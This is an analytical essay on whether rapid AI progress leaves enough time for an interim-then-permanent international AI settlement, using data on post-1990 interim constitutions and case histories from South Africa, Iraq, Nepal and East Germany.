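# Whether Fast AI Progress Leaves Time for a Two-Stage Political Settlement

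## What a two-stage settlement is and why fast AI progress threatens it

In a two-stage settlement, parties first agree on temporary rules, then negotiate lasting ones under them. Since 1990, countries leaving civil war or authoritarian rule have often settled this way, usually by adopting an interim constitution before a final one. South Africa is the best-known case. Ludsin (2011), in *Peacemaking and Constitution-Drafting*, describes the deadlock there in the early 1990s. The governing National Party wanted to settle the whole constitution while it still held power, but the African National Congress would accept only a text written by an elected assembly. They compromised on an interim constitution that laid down 34 principles, gave an elected assembly two years to write the permanent text, and required a new Constitutional Court to certify that the text followed the principles.

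Governments could try something similar with advanced AI by agreeing on limits quickly, then using the time those limits provide to work out who controls the technology and how countries share its benefits. But lasting terms have usually taken years to negotiate, and in some forecasts AI goes from automating its own research to far surpassing people in only months.

The first stage of a two-stage settlement is a temporary agreement, including the time needed to reach it and put it into force. In the second stage, the parties negotiate a lasting agreement, approve it and put it into force.

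### Interim constitutions and peace agreements

*Interim Constitutions* (Zulueta-Fülscher, 2015), a policy paper for the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, defines an interim constitution as one that serves as a country's supreme law for a limited period and provides for the process that will lead to a final constitution. By that definition, countries adopted thirty interim constitutions between 1990 and 2014, twenty of them in places that were at war or had recently been.

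A peace agreement is a contract between the parties to a war, often of uncertain legal standing. It works only while they consent to it, perhaps with an outside power as guarantor, whereas courts can in principle enforce an interim constitution. All thirty interim constitutions include terms on how the final one will come about, but only about a third of peace agreements deal with constitutional questions. Peace agreements usually cover ceasefires, refugees and amnesties. The two types can overlap in practice. Rwanda's 1993 peace accords also served as its interim constitution, and Zulueta-Fülscher concedes that interim constitutions, too, depend first of all on whether the parties choose to comply.

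*What We've Learned*, from the University of Edinburgh research programme PSRP, lists four routes from a peace process to a final constitution. One goes directly from a ceasefire or partial peace. The other three, the two-stage settlements, pass through transitional political arrangements, an interim constitution or both.

An AI settlement between countries would be more like a peace agreement than a constitution, because no court could hold the United States and China to an interim text the way South Africa's Constitutional Court held the constitutional assembly to its 34 principles. Past constitutional negotiations are therefore better evidence of how long such bargaining takes than of whether the parties would obey the result.

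### Why parties settle in two stages

A lasting constitution is hard to write during a war because it needs physical security, some trust and wide consultation, which are all scarce in wartime. Yet the fighters may refuse to stop until they get constitutional change. Ludsin proposes writing enough to stop the violence and leaving the permanent text for calmer times. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2003) reached much the same view, arguing that nobody can write a democratic constitution in haste and that an interim one can meet the urgent need for a framework of government while the longer process stays open.

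Temporary terms are also easier to accept, because a party that gives way now can argue the point again later. In Nepal the Maoist insurgents wanted the interim constitution to guarantee a federal state, and the main parties refused to mention federalism. Both accepted a clause about ending the "centralized and unitary" form of the state. The Maoists took this to imply federalism and moved on. (Protests in the southern plains soon forced an explicit guarantee, which the parties added by amendment.)

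A two-stage settlement also lets armed groups and a few political leaders negotiate an interim text without lasting damage to the legitimacy of the final one, as long as they open the process to wider participation afterwards. South Africa's elected assembly, for example, received more than two million submissions from the public.

The last reason for deferring hard questions is ignorance. In *Deciding not to decide*, Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) explain why drafters defer by distinguishing decision costs from error costs. Decision costs are the costs of reaching agreement, and they rise when the parties mistrust each other, hide information or hold out for more. Error costs come from settling a question too early and getting it wrong. Deferral can lower both, since it reduces what is at stake today and lets people decide once they know more. Ginsburg and Dixon study clauses that leave a matter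 to later legislation, which are a narrower tool than an interim constitution. Of the 981 national constitutions in their sample, 579 contained at least one such clause among the 120 issues they checked. Drafters evidently find deferral useful, though the count cannot show that the later decisions were any better.

Deferral also has risks. Ginsburg and Dixon warn that later legislators may never take up the question, and that the people who deferred it lose control of the answer. Interim constitutions also don't reliably end wars. By Zulueta-Fülscher's count, fighting resumed or never stopped in 14 of the 18 to 20 conflict-affected countries that adopted one. She still regards time as the most important thing an interim constitution contributes, and I think the reasons above support her view. But those reasons all assume that the world will change little while people negotiate.

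### Takeoff and a century of technology in a decade

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI, so each advance speeds up the next. Takeoff would end in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a period of fast AI progress might affect politics, starting from a gap in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the effective number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running an AI model of given ability fell about tenfold a year while the computing power available to run models grew about 2.5-fold. This gap has little effect on the growth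 of total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI's total contribution rivals that of humans, total research effort starts to grow much faster.

They estimate that a 600-fold rise in research effort over ten years, a little under a doubling each year, would yield as much technological progress as a century at the old rate. Their model allows for easy discoveries running out and for researchers in parallel duplicating one another's work. Even in their conservative case, which assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, research effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

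AI self-improvement would add to this progress. Better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, but this loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of that at roughly even, and their projection of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on it.

The argument for fast progress is weakest where research depends on laboratory experiments. More thinking does little to speed up work whose pace is set by experiments, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in thinking to 10,000-fold, which their conservative case still exceeds a thousand times over. But that allowance is a guess, and extra thinking doesn't help where experiments are a hard limit. They answer that fields such as mathematics and computer science could still advance quickly,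 and that AI could design far more informative experiments. They consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Much less progress than that could threaten a political settlement, since software and AI research are among the fields that depend least on laboratories, and a lead in them could itself shift power.

People would not speed up to match faster technical progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last hundred years of technology with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Interim constitutions that have ended lasted three and a half years on average, according to Zulueta-Fülscher. At a century of progress per decade,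 that would put 35 years' worth of technical change between the temporary terms and the lasting ones.

Some decisions made in that period would be very hard to reverse, a condition known as lock-in. A ruler with an army and civil service of loyal AI systems would no longer need human supporters, who can desert. AI systems can also preserve a regime's values unchanged. Lock-in becomes more likely if one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its terms on all others.

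MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until we get superintelligence right and can ask it what to do, but they give several reasons why this fails for others. Some dangers come too early. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and it would then control whatever more capable systems came later. Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much, because the people involved still have to learn, consult and agree.

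Some bargains are also possible only behind a veil of ignorance. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, defines a veil rule as one that restrains self-interest by leaving decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources may look better than a one-in-five chance of all of them, but a party that knows it has won no longer has this reason to share.

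MacAskill and Moorhouse do favour postponing some decisions. They suggest a temporary international ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people can deliberate with the help of superintelligence before anyone claims other star systems. This is effectively a two-stage settlement. If AI will soon teach people a great deal, there is a stronger case for leaving hard questions until later, but also less time to answer them.

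### Two ways speed can defeat the method

The simpler danger is that time runs out. Governments could agree on temporary limits, start negotiating the lasting terms, and still be arguing when one of them gains a decisive advantage. What happens to the temporary rules then depends partly on how the parties wrote them. *Interview with Ozan Varol* (Albert 2013) quotes the legal scholar's definition of a temporary constitution as one that lapses on its expiry date unless re-enacted. An AI agreement of that type could leave countries with no rules just when they most need them. Without an expiry date, they would keep rules meant for weaker systems. Temporary rules tend to last anyway. Zulueta-Fülscher found that among the 21 interim constitutions that led to a successor, the system of government rarely changed.

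Power can also shift between the stages, in which case the second stage may finish on schedule but only formalize the winners' position. Something like this happened in Afghanistan. The Bonn Agreement of December 2001 set up a transition on the assumption that the Taliban had lost, and a new constitution followed about two years later, in January 2004. According to Ludsin, regional warlords had meanwhile grown stronger through their alliance with the United States, and their factions dominated both the drafting and the assembly that adopted the text. Nepal's politicians, by contrast, missed repeated deadlines and finished their constitution only in 2015, but no party had the majority to dictate terms, and the civil war did not resume.

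A longer deadline helps when negotiators are merely slow. But if one side gains strength every month, a longer deadline makes the final terms more lopsided, and that side has a reason to stall. Ludsin lists stalling for advantage among the main reasons two-stage processes fail, even without new technology.

### Time needed and time available

A two-stage settlement on AI is feasible only if the parties can reach the first stage and complete the second in the time between a recognised warning and the point where one party can ignore the others.

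A warning has to be recognised, because negotiations won't start if nobody acts on it. If each advance is modest, governments may not agree that anything unusual has begun until much of the available time has passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a marker for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

The end point, when one party can ignore the others, is harder to date. If a moderate lead in AI gave one party a large military lead, it might be able to ignore the others well before superintelligence. Or several countries might keep pace with each other, so that the point never comes and *A* is long. The comparison is also only a minimum test, because bargaining power can become unequal long before anyone can ignore the rest. A settlement reached in time may still be bad for whoever fell behind.

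*A* is not fixed either. A ceasefire pauses the fighting that makes writing a constitution urgent, but a temporary AI agreement adds no time if development continues at full speed. If the agreement slows the leading developers, only *F* has to fit into the time that unrestrained progress allows, and *S* can use whatever time the limits add. Agreement before any warning would shorten *F*, and AI help with drafting and negotiation might shorten both *F* and *S*.

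## Comparative data: how long interim constitutions have lasted

Countries that completed a second stage after 1990 typically took about three years. Including countries that never finished raises the figure to four or five years. Both figures were calculated from the dates in Zulueta-Fülscher's survey of thirty interim constitutions, with a few later outcomes added.

### Which cases the survey includes

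Zulueta-Fülscher searched several databases, including ones at Princeton and the University of Chicago, for texts that met her definition of an interim constitution. Nineteen of the texts she found are African, six are Asian and five are European.

The list leaves out settlements for part of a country, such as Bougainville in Papua New Guinea. It also omits Croatia, Slovenia and Macedonia, whose interim texts were amendments to the old Yugoslav constitution, and Georgia, whose original document was unavailable. The omission of Hungary is more serious, because anyone planning a two-stage settlement would want to know how often temporary rules become permanent. Hungary's interim constitution of 1989 became permanent after an attempt to write a successor failed.

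Of the 30 texts, 18 led to a final constitution, 3 led only to another interim one, and 9 were still in force in September 2015.

### Durations of the completed cases

The table below gives the gap in calendar years between each interim text and the final constitution, for the 18 completed cases.

| Years | Cases |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Togo |
| 1 | Egypt, Iraq, Madagascar, Thailand (2006), Ukraine |
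| 2 | Lithuania |
| 3 | Afghanistan, Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa |
| 4 | Burundi, Ethiopia |
| 5 | Chad, Poland |
| 7 | Albania, Kosovo |
| 8 | Nepal |
| 10 | Rwanda |

The median is three years. The mean is 3.7, close to the 3.5 that Zulueta-Fülscher reports for all the interim constitutions that had ended.

Counting in calendar years can misstate a single country's gap between interim and permanent constitutions by almost a year in either direction. Iraq's interim law dates from March 2004 and voters approved the permanent constitution in October 2005, so a gap of 19 months appears as one year.

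The Congo's interim period lasted either three years or twelve, depending on the starting date. The country adopted a transitional constitution in 1994, but Laurent Kabila seized power in 1997 and ruled by decree. A second transitional constitution followed in 2003 and a final one in 2006. The table counts from 2003. Counting from 1994 would raise the median for all 18 countries to three and a half years. The survey gives 2003–2006 in its list of completed cases but also describes the Congo as one of two countries that took more than ten years.

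According to the survey, a majority of interim constitutions also led to a final one within one or two years, but it lists only seven that did (Egypt, Iraq, Lithuania, Madagascar, Thailand, Togo and Ukraine). That is fewer than a quarter of the thirty texts, and a minority of the 18 that led to a final constitution. The dates would support the weaker claim that most of those 18 took five years or less.

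None of these figures includes the first stage, negotiating the interim constitution. In South Africa, the best-known success, negotiations began in 1990, according to Ludsin. The interim constitution took effect in 1994 and the final one in February 1997, so the whole process took about seven years, more than half of it in the first stage.

### What the fast cases have in common

In several of the seven fast cases, one side could largely set the timetable. Thailand's and Madagascar's interim constitutions followed coups, and Egypt's rulers issued theirs by decree. In Iraq, the American-led occupation authority created the ten-man committee that drafted the interim law, and the US government pressed for a short second stage. Lithuania and Ukraine were replacing Soviet-era constitutions in peacetime. Only Togo's interim constitution looks much like a bargain between domestic rivals. The government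 and the opposition agreed to hold a national conference, which wrote the interim text and allowed a year for the transition.

Countries at war or recently at war took longer. Of the 18 completed cases, the ten in that group took a median of four years, and the other eight took a median of a year and a half. Other factors can also cause delay, since Poland took five years and Albania seven without a war.

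Rival governments negotiating over AI would resemble the parties in Nepal or Burundi more than a Thai junta, because none of them could write the final terms alone. If one government could, the second stage might well be quick, but it would involve little negotiation.

### Cases that never finished

A median of completed cases is biased towards short durations because it leaves out interim arrangements that have not ended. Eritrea's, for example, were 23 years old in 2015 and did not count towards the median.

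Two of the nine cases that were open in 2015 have since produced a final constitution, the Central African Republic in 2016 and Thailand in 2017. Each took about three years. Thailand may replace its constitution, since voters agreed in February 2026 that the country should write another. That process needs two more referendums and could take at least two more years, according to International IDEA's *Tracking Constitutional Change* (2026).

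Burkina Faso held elections in 2015 and went back to its 1991 constitution. Sudan's interim constitution ended when President Omar al-Bashir was overthrown in 2019. Another temporary charter replaced it, and civil war broke out in 2023. Eritrea ratified a constitution in 1997, but its government never put it into force. War had disrupted the drafting in Libya and Yemen by 2015, and ten years later neither country had a permanent constitution.

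South Sudan has had a transitional constitution since independence in 2011. In mid-2026 its parliament postponed the permanent constitution until after elections planned for December, according to *South Sudan's parliament amends peace agreement to allow elections* (2026), a report on International IDEA's news site ConstitutionNet. The United Nations' *Situation in South Sudan* (2026) describes the ruling party's changes to the peace agreement as unilateral. In September the president signed the thirteenth amendment to the transitional constitution, according to ConstitutionNet's *South Sudan's president signs constitutional amendment clearing the way for elections* (2026).

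Somalia has come closer to adopting a permanent constitution. Its provisional constitution of August 2012 left several basic questions to a review that was due to end in August 2016, according to Jawari's *On the Finalization of the Constitutional Review Process in Somalia*. Parliament approved the last amendments in March 2026, nearly ten years late. *From Provisional to Permanent Constitution* (Schmidt, 2026) notes that three of the six member states had by then stopped cooperating with the federal government and that the text still needed a referendum.

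If consecutive interim texts in the same country count as one attempt, the survey contains 27 attempts, of which 20 have produced a final constitution and seven have not. Ranking all 27 by duration, with the seven unfinished ones last, gives a median of four years. The median rises to five if the attempts in the Congo and Burundi are measured from their first interim text instead of their last.

Even this estimate omits countries that never agreed on an interim constitution. Attempts to write constitutions fail "with relative frequency", according to ConstitutionNet's *How Constitution-making Fails and What We Can Learn from It*, either because the parties cannot agree on a text or because nobody ratifies it. For AI, the most likely failure may be never reaching the first stage, and we cannot use a list of interim constitutions to estimate how often that happens.

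Completing a constitution is also a lenient test of success. The survey classes a country as conflict-affected at 25 battle deaths a year, so even a small insurgency counts. By that standard, most of the conflict-affected countries relapsed or never stopped fighting, including four that completed a constitution: Afghanistan, Chad, the Congo and Iraq.

### Interim texts since 2015

Syria shows how short the first stage can be when one side controls it. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, their leader Ahmed al-Sharaa became transitional president. On 2 March 2025 he appointed seven people to draft a constitutional declaration, and he signed it on 13 March without public consultation on the draft. According to Abebe, Hickey and colleagues in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, the declaration provides for a five-year transition but contains no roadmap to a final constitution.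 They report that by May 2026 only 130 of the 210 seats in the new parliament had been filled, and the permanent text did not seem to be a priority.

A Palestinian committee began work on an interim constitution in August 2025 and submitted a draft in February 2026. The draft still needs a referendum, which is hard to hold while Israel controls Gaza and the West Bank. Madagascar, one of the fast cases in the older data, is in transition again after a military takeover in 2025, with a constitutional referendum planned for June 2027.

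These cases are too recent to change the median, but they may point to slower settlements, since Abebe and colleagues think growing polarisation is making constitutional agreement harder to reach.

### Why second stages go wrong

The first of Ludsin's three main reasons is haste. Where fighting seems likely to resume, negotiators push for a final constitution quickly, hoping it will succeed where the interim one failed, so the parties face the hardest questions before they have built any trust. Iraq's drafters, for example, had less than three months.

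The second is that a party may expect to gain by waiting. Vicki Jackson, a constitutional scholar whom Ludsin quotes, observes that agreement is especially hard when a powerful group thinks it could get a better deal later. Bangladesh is a recent example, although it had an interim government rather than an interim constitution. After an uprising removed Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024, the interim government wanted the parties to agree on reforms. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which expected to win the next election, wanted to hold it first. In February 2026 the party won more than two-thirds of the seats with just under half the vote, and then refused to let its members join the assembly that was supposed to carry out the reforms.

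The last reason is that the people who negotiated the interim deal may refuse to share control of the final one. In Afghanistan, this refusal let warlords' factions dominate the drafting of the constitution.

Zulueta-Fülscher presents all three as causes of delay and adds a fourth, institutions too weak to enforce what the parties agreed. But only stalling clearly makes the second stage longer. Iraq and Afghanistan, Ludsin's main examples of haste and of refusal to share power, finished fairly quickly, but important groups did not accept the result. A short second stage can therefore be a sign that a group was left out.

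Deadlines have been a weak remedy. About a third of the interim constitutions set none, and the rest allowed from a few months to six years. Roughly a fifth of the deadlines passed without a final text, including those in Chad, the Congo, Libya, Nepal and Yemen. A deadline can also give political parties leverage. Each extension in Nepal needed a two-thirds vote, and the Maoists twice demanded the government's resignation in return for their votes.

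Temporary arrangements can also last for generations. Lebanon has repeatedly adopted power-sharing rules that were meant to apply only until its people felt more like one nation. Ludsin argues that nearly a century of these arrangements has mostly deepened the country's divisions and postponed violence.

### When a temporary text is worth having

In *Playing for constitutional time*, Ginsburg and Alston (2017) consider interim constitutions together with transitional provisions, the clauses that manage the changeover to a new constitution. Both put a time limit on constitutional rules, which people normally expect to last. The chapter offers a theory of when such limits are useful. Ginsburg's earlier work with Dixon suggests that the answer depends on whether waiting makes agreement easier, or mistakes less likely, by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of living under temporary rules.

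After a civil war, waiting can make agreement easier and mistakes less likely. Tempers cool, former enemies see each other keep promises, and everyone learns which interim institutions work. With AI, waiting should also make mistakes less likely, because governments would learn more about the technology each month. But it could make agreement harder, because they would also learn who was going to lead.

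"Temporary Constitutions", by Ozan Varol, examines the benefits and drawbacks of constitutional texts that expire automatically. A fixed expiry date addresses one worry about interim rules, that they become hard to change. In later work that Zulueta-Fülscher cites, Varol attributes this "stickiness" partly to people's preference for the status quo and their tendency to judge alternatives against it. Zulueta-Fülscher herself thinks rules become harder to change the longer they stay in place. If she is right, a second stage that takes eight years leaves less open to decision than one that takes two, whatever the interim text was meant to do.

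The survey offers some support for the idea that interim arrangements persist through inertia. Countries rarely changed from a republic to a monarchy, or from a unitary to a federal state, between the interim text and its successor. Smaller changes were more common, and seven countries added a second chamber of parliament. But parties may also have kept the interim arrangements because they liked them, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

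### Drafting is faster than agreement

Drafting usually takes months. Bangladesh's constitutional commission, announced in October 2024, delivered its proposals in January 2025. The parties did not agree on a reform charter until October 2025, and although more than two-thirds of voters endorsed it in February 2026, the reforms stalled in the new parliament. Ghana's review committee, which was amending a working constitution in peacetime, produced its recommendations in less than a year. The recommendations now need the votes of legislators who stand to lose patronage, and some also need 75% approval in a referendum.

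Somalia's experts had draft amendments to five chapters ready for the parliamentary session of April to July 2025, but held them back because the political climate was too hostile. They went on to other chapters, and parliament approved all the amendments in March 2026, so faster drafting would have saved little time.

South Africa took two years, longer than these cases, but its elected assembly spent much of that time explaining the choices and gathering opinions. Polls suggested that its campaign reached nearly three-quarters of the population.

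### Whether slower or more open drafting lasts longer

Many specialists think an interim stage helps. Zulueta-Fülscher quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Easterday, who argues that a longer gap between a peace agreement and constitution-drafting allows more deliberation and can improve the constitution's chances. The survey *Constitution Making Processes of Post Conflict Countries* finds that a constitution is unlikely to last if dominant groups had no part in making it. The survey recommends starting with an interim power-sharing deal that guarantees the main parties a place.

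Constitutions drafted quickly seem to have been shorter-lived. Egypt's army suspended the country's 2012 constitution within a year. Thailand's 2007 constitution lasted until the 2014 coup, and Madagascar's 2010 constitution lasted until the military takeover of 2025. South Africa and Poland took longer to draft their constitutions and have kept them since 1997.

But this pattern does not show that fast drafting shortens a constitution's life. An army that can impose a constitution quickly can often discard it too, so military power could explain both the short drafting and the short life. Not all quickly drafted constitutions have collapsed, either. Iraq still has its 2005 constitution despite years of war. With 18 completed cases that differ in so many ways, statistical adjustment could do little to isolate the effect of an extra year of drafting.

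Public participation raises a similar difficulty, because it may give a text legitimacy without giving anyone the power to enforce it. Bangladesh's reformers surveyed tens of thousands of households and won their referendum comfortably, but the majority party still blocked the result.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as success. The conference report *Workshop on Constitution Building Processes* (2007) notes that drafting can teach political leaders to work together even if voters reject the document. Bisarya (2016), in *Performance of constitutions*, adds that it is hard to know how much a constitution affected a country's later history, or what would have happened under a different one. Bisarya suggests paying more attention to transitional provisions, partly because researchers can fairly easily check whether a government has set up a promised court or held an election on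 time. These checks show whether a government carried out the plan, but they don't show whether a slower process would have produced a better plan.

South Africa was able to spend two years on public consultation partly because its violence, though severe, never became a full civil war. The same conditions may also have helped its constitution survive, so it is hard to tell how much the consultation itself contributed.

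## Case histories: second stages that were hurried, delayed or overtaken

The length of a transition does not show what took up the time. Extra lawyers can speed up the drafting of a constitution, but they cannot hurry an election or bring back a party that has walked out. East Germany's drafters worked quickly and still finished too late. The dates for South Africa, Iraq and Nepal are good enough to distinguish delays caused by drafting, elections and walkouts.

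### South Africa, 1990 to 1997

South Africa's government announced in February 1990 that it would negotiate with the liberation movements. Formal multiparty talks opened in December 1991 and collapsed in June 1992. *Interim Constitutions in Post-Conflict Settings* (Davies, 2014) reports that private talks between the National Party and the African National Congress then produced a timetable for an elected assembly, with a coalition government in the meantime. Negotiators finished the interim constitution in November 1993, in a second round of multiparty talks.

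The ANC accepted an interim constitution grudgingly. It had preferred rule by decree while an elected body wrote the permanent text, which it expected to happen quickly. *Constitutional Reform*, an entry in the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix database, records that in March 1992 the ANC proposed giving this body four months, then dissolving it and holding new elections if it failed. The parties eventually allowed two years.

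The 34 principles moved some of the hardest bargaining into the first stage. They required, among other things, universally accepted rights, special majorities for amendments, independent watchdogs, and provinces with powers not substantially weaker than those in the interim text. The assembly could write what it liked within those limits. The principles therefore excluded the outcomes each side feared most before the second stage began, but the parties had needed almost four years to reach that point.

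The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* received assent on 25 January 1994 and took effect on 27 April, during the first election open to all races. The new parliament also served as the Constitutional Assembly and first sat on 9 May. Adopting a new constitution required a two-thirds majority, so the ANC, with about 64% of the seats, needed other parties' votes.

Under the original rules, the president had to dissolve Parliament if the two years ran out. The assembly relaxed this rule on 29 March 1996, less than six weeks before the deadline. The Constitutional Assembly's *Briefing Memorandum* (1996) explains the new procedure. If the vote planned for 8 May fell short of two-thirds, a panel of experts would have 30 days to suggest amendments. If that failed too, a simple majority could send a text to the Constitutional Court and then to a referendum, where it would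 need 60%. Parliament would dissolve only if the text lost the referendum or if no text won a simple majority. A newly elected assembly would then have one year to adopt a constitution, which would need the votes of 60% of its members.

Parties had little to gain from blocking the text, because the ANC could pass a constitution alone at the 60% threshold if it repeated its 1994 result. But the ANC would lose months if the text were blocked, and would have to risk a referendum or an election. The parties drafted some of the contentious clauses only shortly before the vote, and on 8 May the assembly adopted the text with about 86% in favour.

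South Africa's Constitutional Court heard objections in July and on 6 September unanimously refused to certify the constitutional text. The court's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) restates the grounds, including that the text gave the provinces too little power, made the bill of rights too easy to amend and did not protect individual employers' right to bargain collectively. The judges thought that none of these problems should be a serious obstacle to a corrected version.

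South Africa's Constitutional Assembly had a legal opinion on possible ways to fix the rejected text by 9 September 1996, and its management committee met on 12 September. The assembly passed an amended text on 11 October, five weeks after the Constitutional Court refused to certify the first one, although the rules allowed three months. The Court held new hearings in November and certified the text on 4 December. President Nelson Mandela signed it on 10 December, and it took effect on 4 February 1997.

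Court review and correction therefore took seven months, including five weeks of redrafting. The negotiators of 1993 had not set a procedure in case the Court rejected the text. The assembly added one in the same amendments of March 1996. Without it, a rejection could have left the country without an approved text or an agreed way to correct the rejected one.

### Iraq, 2004 to 2005

Iraq's interim constitution, the Transitional Administrative Law, was signed on 8 March 2004 and took effect on 28 June. It called for an elected assembly by the end of January 2005, a draft constitution by 15 August and a referendum by 15 October. The assembly could have up to six more months for the draft if it asked by 1 August.

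*Iraq's Constitutional Process II* (Morrow 2005) gives a chronology of what followed. Jonathan Morrow worked for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) and spent July and August 2005 in Baghdad with the negotiators. Iraqis voted on 30 January 2005. Many Sunni Arabs boycotted the election and insurgents intimidated others, so Sunni Arabs won 17 of the 275 seats despite being perhaps 15 to 20% of the population. The winning parties took until 28 April to form a cabinet. They set up a drafting committee without Sunni Arab representation on 10 May, and did not agree to include Sunni Arabs until 16 June.

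The Sunni Arab members attended their first meeting on 8 July, when 159 of the 197 days between the election and the deadline had passed. On 19 July gunmen killed one of them, and others stayed away until the 25th. On 8 August Shia and Kurdish party leaders took over the negotiations in private meetings and seldom invited the Sunni Arabs. By then the committee had worked with all three communities for a month, including the week of the walkout.

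The committee's chairman, Humam Hamoudi, told members on 31 July that he wanted to extend the work to 15 September. Senior Kurdish negotiators and several Shia politicians agreed, and the speaker expected a formal request the next day. But the American ambassador, Zalmay Khalilzad, had been pressing party leaders to keep the August date, and the assembly did not ask for more time. Morrow considers this pressure the main reason. Davies attributes the hurry to a promise by President George W. Bush that Iraq would have a constitution before the American elections of November 2006. Even a draft finished in February 2006, the end of the full extension, would have left time for a referendum before those elections.

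The assembly missed the deadline anyway. On 15 August it amended the interim constitution to give itself another week. It announced three more days on the 22nd and an open-ended delay on the 25th, apparently without amending the constitution again, which exposed it to the charge of acting illegally. It received a draft on 28 August and approved a final version on 18 September, three days after the date Hamoudi had asked for, so refusing the extension saved no time.

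A few days before the referendum on Iraq's constitution, Shia and Kurdish leaders promised that the next parliament would appoint a committee to propose amendments within four months. In return, the Iraqi Islamic Party, a moderate Sunni group, endorsed the text. Most Sunni Arab organisations still opposed it. A two-thirds "no" vote in any three of the eighteen provinces would have defeated it. The "no" vote reached 97% in Anbar and 82% in Salahaddin, but only 55% in Ninevah, and the constitution passed.

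The late bargain had created a third stage, which went badly. In August 2008, *Iraq's Constitutional Process Goes Awry* (Hiltermann, 2008) reported several missed deadlines. Parliament never adopted the promised amendments.

More time in 2005 might have won Sunni consent, and Morrow argues that it would have produced a better result. Some Sunni leaders were coming round to self-government for the provinces, and their negotiators never strongly opposed Kurdish autonomy. But in interviews in late July, 52% of Sunni Arabs thought federalism would divide the country. Shia opinion had been similar a year earlier and had shifted over several months of discussion. The Sunni Arab team was also the least prepared, whereas the Kurdish parties had draft texts, agreed limits on what they would concede, and foreign constitutional lawyers.

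Morrow also gives evidence for the other side. In July a powerful Shia party began demanding the right to form a large southern region. Sunni Arab negotiators feared this would leave their community between two oil-rich regions run by others. The Shia and Kurdish parties would not reopen the terms they had agreed between themselves. Some Shia and Kurdish politicians alleged that the Sunni negotiators wanted to miss the deadline, because the interim constitution would then require new elections, in which Sunni Arabs could expect more seats.

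USIP's *Draft Constitution Gained, but an Important Opportunity Was Lost* blames the rush for worsening polarisation, but it is based on Morrow's report and adds no independent evidence. In *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, Morrow puts more weight on the deeper conflict and describes a constitution that confirmed a breakup already well under way.

The failed review is a rough test of whether more time would have helped. Sunni parties took part in the December 2005 election and in the later talks on amendments, which had far more time than the original drafting but still produced no agreement. By then, though, Iraq was in a sectarian war, which would have made any bargain harder. Six more months in 2005 might well have won some Sunni votes and made the process less resented, but they are much less likely to have settled the dispute over a southern region.

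### Nepal, 2007 to 2015

Nepal adopted its interim constitution in January 2007, two months after the peace agreement that ended a ten-year civil war. The parties planned to elect a Constituent Assembly that June, but postponed the vote twice and held it in April 2008. The 601-member assembly first sat on 28 May and had two years to write a constitution.

The assembly was also the country's legislature. Davies calls this a distraction from the constitutional work, and the political record supports that view. The assembly elected four prime ministers in four years, and one of those elections took seventeen rounds of voting, from July 2010 to February 2011.

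The assembly's committees had produced most of their draft chapters by early 2010. The main remaining obstacle was disagreement over the number, boundaries and names of the new provinces. The Maoists and many ethnic and regional groups wanted provinces that would give historically excluded communities more power, while the older parties feared that such provinces would divide the country.

The assembly extended its own term four times, by a year, three months, three months and six months. In November 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the next extension had to be the last. The parties came close to a deal in May 2012 but did not reach one, and the assembly's term expired at the end of that month, after four years.

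The interim constitution did not say what came next. Nepal had no elected assembly for some twenty months. Voters chose a second one in November 2013, and the Maoists fell from first place to third. The election changed the bargaining position of the main supporters of ethnic provinces, as any new assembly could have done, but it did not settle the question. The second assembly began work in January 2014 and missed its own deadline of 22 January 2015. (Zulueta-Fülscher puts this deadline in February.)

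On 25 April 2015 an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people. On 8 June, 44 days later, four large parties signed a sixteen-point agreement that provided for eight provinces and left their boundaries to a later commission. The parties had other reasons to settle. The Maoists were weaker, the parties expected a change of prime minister once the constitution was in place, and the government was under heavy criticism for its response to the disaster. The earthquake seems to have made further delay look indefensible, but it did not speed up the drafting.

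The agreement would have deferred the boundary dispute once more, but the Supreme Court objected that the constitution itself had to define the provinces. Party leaders gave the public two days in July to comment on the draft constitution. In early August they drew a map with six provinces, and later that month they replaced it with one that had seven. In the southern plains, Madhesi and Tharu groups protested that the new boundaries split their communities, and more than 40 people died in the unrest before the constitution took effect.

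The assembly passed the constitution on 16 September with about 85% of its members in favour, and it took effect on the 20th. Most Madhesi parties boycotted the vote. Protesters then blocked the main crossings from India, and shortages of fuel and medicine lasted into February 2016. Nepal's government accused India of supporting the protesters. In January 2016, parliament amended the constitution to meet some of their demands on representation. After eight years of delay, the final agreement was rushed and left out some of the people it most affected.

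### East Germany, 1989 to 1990

East Germany kept its communist constitution, without the clause that guaranteed the ruling party's leading role, so it had no interim constitution in Zulueta-Fülscher's sense. The government shared influence with the Central Round Table, a forum of old parties and new opposition groups that first met on 7 December 1989, four weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. This arrangement worked like a first stage, because the parties agreed to hold a free election on 6 May 1990 and, at their first meeting, set up a working group to draft a new constitution.

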